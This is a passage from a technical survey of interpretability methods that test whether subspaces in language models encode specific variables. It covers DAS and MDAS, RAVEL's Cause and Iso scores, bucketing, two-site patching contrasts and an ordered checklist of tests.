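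| Position of the right choice | Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) | 49 (99) |
| Answer letter | Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) | 35 (99) |
| Carry in addition | Llama-3.1-8B | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – | 35 (45) |

The new methods improved the average score by 8 to 12 points on city attributes. They improved it by at most 4 points on multiple-choice questions, and this result is less certain because there were only 110 training questions and 50 questions in each test set. The orthogonal method didn't improve the score for the carry.

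The city task is to change one attribute and leave the others alone, but a whole-state patch replaces them all. The low scores for copying the whole state therefore don't necessarily mean that the learned methods overshoot.

The improvement on cities is only weak evidence that Llama stores these attributes in a nonlinear code. The nonlinear method used its MLP only during training, so the MLP may just have helped the search find better features. The method also did no better on cities than the simpler orthogonal method, which suggests that the MLP's extra flexibility didn't cause the gain.

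Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may be expressive enough to find features that aren't in the model. They call for more controls to show that a method isolates a concept the model already has, rather than learning the variable itself. Two such controls would be to run both methods on an untrained copy of Llama and to test them on cities absent from the training data.

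## Tests of whether an attribution holds when other variables change

In the city task from the BlackboxNLP competition, a swap has to change one attribute of a city and leave the others alone. An ordinary IIA score covers only the variable the researcher is looking for, so it can't show whether the other attributes changed. If several variables share a subspace, swapping it may transfer the intended variable every time and change the others too. To detect this, a researcher has to vary something else in the experiment, such as the question in the prompt, the pair of inputs or the state of a second component.

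### Changing one attribute and keeping the others

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of facts about five kinds of entity, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates. Each city has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Huang and colleagues patched the residual stream of Llama2-7B at the last token of the city's name. If a subspace there holds only the continent, replacing its value for Paris with its value from the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city" should change the completion of "Paris is in the continent of" from "Europe" to "Asia". The model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

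The benchmark has a score for each requirement and a third that averages them:

Cause = share of swaps after which the target attribute takes its source value

Iso = share of swaps after which another attribute keeps its base value, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso)

Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed multi-task DAS (MDAS), which adds a loss for isolation:

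L = L_Cause + average of L_Iso over the other attributes

MDAS is trained with two cross-entropy losses, one for producing the source's value of the target attribute and one for keeping the base's values of the other attributes. Across all five kinds of entity, it raised the Disentangle score from 56.5% to 60.1% on new entities and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new prompts. Copying the whole state scored about 40%.

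| Target attribute | Tested on | DAS: Cause, Iso | MDAS: Cause, Iso | Disentangle, DAS and MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six city attributes | new cities | 73%, 51% | 57%, 90% | 62%, 73% |
| Language | new cities | 74%, 36% | 52%, 86% | 55%, 69% |
| Language | new prompts | 54%, 28% | 20%, 90% | 41%, 55% |

Better isolation came with a weaker effect. For language on new prompts, MDAS raised the combined score by 14 points, but the swap transferred the source's language only 20% of the time. A swap that changed nothing would still get a combined score of about 50%, because it would leave nearly all the other attributes intact. For the past tense of verbs, the MDAS swap had almost no effect, transferring the source's form for only 1.2% of new verbs.

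The magnitude code x = 3A + B shows why averaging the Cause and Iso scores is risky. Copying x from the source always transfers B but preserves A only when the base and source have the same A, so Cause is 100% and Iso is 50%. Leaving x unchanged always preserves A and matches the source's B half the time, so Cause is 50% and Iso is 100%. Both average 75%, so the average can't be used to tell whether an intervention replaced all of x or none of it.

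The competition's version of this task has the same weakness, because half of its test pairs require no change. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, tested random subspaces of Llama-3.1-8B on it. These scored 62% for continent, 51% for country and 56% for language, compared with 75%, 58% and 63% for DAS. Much of the DAS score therefore comes from pairs on which a swap succeeds by having no effect.

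In Huang and colleagues' experiments, all five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. The attributes in each pair may share directions, or later layers might compute the language from the country, in which case changing the country should change the language too. An isolation score can't distinguish these explanations, though the second fits latitude and longitude less well, since neither can be computed from the other. Attributes that seem inseparable at one layer may also be separable at a later one. For country, the Iso score of MDAS rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

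Two features can have purely additive effects even if each affects several variables, so the absence of an interaction doesn't show that either feature is isolated. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) used examples labeled for several concepts and found features that each correlated mostly with one concept and whose effects didn't interact. Steering the top feature for one concept still often changed several others.

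### Finding the inputs on which a swap works

Separate Cause and Iso scores are still averages over many pairs of inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* groups inputs to find where a proposed explanation works. It treats each input as a point in a graph and connects two inputs if swapping between them gives the predicted output in both directions. It then searches for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist. The edge density of the whole graph is the share of its possible connections that exist.

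In the sign code, where x = AB and y = A, this method would show why copying x transfers B only half the time. The graph splits into one bucket for each value of A, and copying x between inputs in the same bucket works even when it has to change the answer.

The paper's first experiment had a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" from three true-or-false conditions. At one site, DAS found a direction for the final answer with an IIA of about 78%. The main bucket contained mostly inputs where "o₁ and o₂" is false. For these inputs the answer equals o₃, so a direction that encodes only o₃ can be mistaken for one that encodes the answer.

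Suppose o₃ is false in both inputs, and "o₁ and o₂" is true only in the source. Swapping the answer should change the output from false to true, but swapping o₃ changes nothing. The failed swaps helped the researchers correct the attribution. They added "o₁ and o₂" to the causal model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which recovered the structure of the formula.

The method also exposed a problem with MDAS. The researchers trained an MDAS subspace for language in Llama-3.1-8B and obtained a held-out IIA of only 14.3%, with an edge density of about 10%. IIA was about 98% within each of two buckets, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, but swaps among the remaining cities mostly failed.

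The 98% is weaker evidence than it seems. If people in both cities speak English, the swap should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace with no effect would pass. Pairs that share a language could account for the edge density. For example, if 25% of the cities were English-speaking and 20% Spanish-speaking, 0.25² + 0.20² ≈ 10% of pairs would share one of those languages.

The paper concludes that MDAS isolated language only by collapsing its representation, which fits the low Cause scores in the original benchmark. But the buckets don't establish that the subspace encodes even English or Spanish. A classifier predicted the buckets with 90% accuracy, but it used sparse autoencoder features from the whole activation, not from the learned subspace. A better test would use only pairs of cities with different languages.

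Bucketing showed more clearly where a partly successful hypothesis held in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered who had filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model uses the position of the relevant statement to find the answer. Edge density was 24%, and swaps worked mainly when the relevant statement was among the first three or was the last. The hypothesis therefore explains those cases well, but the six middle positions need another explanation.

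### Patching two components together

RAVEL and bucketing vary the inputs but patch one site at a time. Kadu and colleagues worked out what single-site patches can miss. Suppose component A feeds component B, their outputs are single numbers a and b, and B normally computes the affine function b = ma + c. Patching A lets B recompute, so the pair (a, b) stays on this line. Patching B leaves A at its clean value a₀, so the pair stays on the line a = a₀. Single-site patching therefore reaches only combinations on these two lines.

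The following term is zero on both lines:

g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

Patching one site at a time cannot distinguish two formulas for the output if they differ only by a term that is zero under every single-site patch. For example, suppose a is 0 before patching and B normally copies A, so b = a. The formulas a + b and a + b + a(b − a) then agree whenever a researcher patches only A or only B, because the extra term is zero when b = a or a = 0. If the researcher sets a to 1 and holds b at 0, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0.

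Single-site patches leave part of a cubic polynomial untested. A cubic in a and b has ten coefficients. Each patch varies only a or only b, so the patches test the cubic along two lines. A cubic has four coefficients along each line, and the lines share a point, so the patches determine 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 independent quantities and leave three, or 30%, free. With five sites, a cubic has 56 coefficients and the patches determine 16, which leaves 71.4% free.

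These percentages apply to idealised affine links. Kadu and colleagues prove that if the link is a softmax or a gate, single-site patches can't completely miss a polynomial interaction. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-site patches always registered some effect from a cubic interaction, because real activations don't lie exactly on a line. But in 171 of the runs, the mean square of the interaction g was more than ten times as large when both sites were patched as when only one was. These runs measure how detectable such an interaction would be, and don't show that the models have one.

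To measure an interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues propose the four-point transport contrast. Let Y(u, v) be the output when A's output is forced to u and B's to v, with 0 standing for the clean value. The contrast is

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is B's effect while A is clean. If T is zero, the effect measured with A clean also holds after A has changed. The formula has the same form as the interaction effect described earlier, but it fixes two chosen components instead of comparing one component with everything around it. Patching A alone doesn't give Y(u, 0), because B is recomputed, so the contrast needs two extra runs for each combination.

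Kadu and colleagues used this contrast for the IOI result mentioned earlier, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. The median change of 2.62% in the Name Mover's effect is a root mean square over 256 combinations, relative to the effect's typical size. The largest change within a run had a median of 17.4%. The effect measured with the S-Inhibition head intact is therefore usually a good estimate of the Name Mover's effect after that head changes. But because the experiment fixed the Name Mover's output, it doesn't test the S-Inhibition head's influence on attention.

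In a preregistered repetition on 24 new prompts, the size of the change met both limits in all eight sentence templates. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory because a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive. Most contrasts for those heads were too small to distinguish reliably from numerical noise.

A fitted model could not replace the missing runs. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic model to the single-site results, and it predicted the contrast with a median error of 7.45 logits, whereas assuming no interaction gave an error of 0.010.

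### Testing one subspace on several behaviours

If a network uses a subspace to hold a variable, swapping that subspace should also work in other tasks that depend on the variable. Muratore and Mathis tested this with multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2 2B. They trained subspaces to hold the position of the correct option, on questions whose options were labeled with capital letters. They then froze the subspaces and changed the labels in the source or base question.

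With lowercase letters in both questions, every learned subspace transferred the position 100% of the time. With digits in the source and capital letters in the base, the swap worked on 92.4–95.8% of pairs. With digits in the base, it worked on 45.3–49.3%, compared with about 32% without an intervention. The model answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly, so it must have another way to choose the option. The subspace encodes position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but the evidence that the model relies on it is strong only for letter labels.

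Copying the whole state from a question with capital letters to one with digits worked on only 7.3% of pairs. It often failed because it made the model output the source's letter. The learned subspace's larger effect probably does reflect cleaner isolation here, unlike in many of the cases described earlier where a subspace had a larger effect than whole-state patching.

Muratore and Mathis also offer a method for training on several behaviours without writing a full causal model. The researcher lists the possible answers and gives a rule for how a swap should change them. For cities, the model should give the source's answer if the question is about the swapped attribute and keep its own answer otherwise. This builds isolation into the training target, but the method scored below DAS on all three city attributes in both models tested. The training target uses the model's probabilities, which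 were often spread widely over the listed answers.

### Stating the assumptions behind an attribution

Even a broad set of tests covers only the variables and interventions that researchers include. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers making causal claims should list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Such assumptions include that activation patching doesn't switch on a dormant pathway and that the search in DAS finds a real alignment instead of creating a spurious one. When variables may share a subspace, researchers should also list the assumption that the swap changes no other variable that affects the output.

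Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also report that none of the 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section, but this is much weaker evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details.

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers also state which explanations their evidence can't distinguish. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no search on those data can show whether a subspace represents sentiment alone or both. The researcher needs inputs in which one changes without the other. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The proportion depends on how strictly one reads verbs such as "encodes".

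A fidelity score also depends on how much an experiment changes at once. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compared a digit-recognition network with a reduced version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee proposes confidence intervals for such scores, but acknowledges that they measure sampling error and can't show whether the explanation is right.

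### An order of tests for a suspected shared subspace

A researcher who suspects that several variables share a subspace can combine the tests in this and earlier sections. It makes sense to start with input pairs in which only one variable changes, because the later steps need them.

| Step | Error it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change each variable in the input, alone and together, and record how the activation moves | a link that only the intervention creates | whether the network uses the movement |
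| 2. Copy the whole state at the site | a learned effect larger than the site normally has | which variable is responsible, and whether several effects cancel |
| 3. Swap the subspace and score each variable separately, with doing nothing as a baseline | credit for one variable when the swap changes several, or credit for a subspace with almost no effect | variables nobody has named, and whether later layers derive one variable from another |
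| 4. Group the pairs by the values of the other variables, or bucket them | an attribution that holds only for some inputs | why it fails for the rest |
| 5. Patch two directions or components separately and together | an effect that depends on the state of something else | whether the variables share directions |
| 6. If linear swaps fail, try adding a displacement, then a nonlinear map tested on an untrained network and on new kinds of input | a function missed because the code is nonlinear | whether the network uses the variable or the map computes it |
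| 7. Freeze the subspace and test it on another task or format | an attribution that holds for only one kind of prompt | which other routes the network uses |

For a subspace found by a flexible linear map, sweeping the activation across the learned plane is a useful addition to step 1.

In the magnitude code, copying x in step 3 replaces both variables, which shows that they share a subspace. The displacement in step 6 then changes only B.

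The sign code is harder to recognise. Copying x seems to fail at step 3, and step 4 shows that whether it works depends on A. Step 5 reveals an interaction, but the same interaction would appear in the earlier network that multiplies two separately stored variables, P and Q.

Step 1 distinguishes these two networks because changing A alone moves both coordinates in the sign code, while changing P alone moves only one coordinate in the other network. The result depends on which variables the researcher chooses to change. With AB and A as the variables, step 1 shows no sharing in the sign code.
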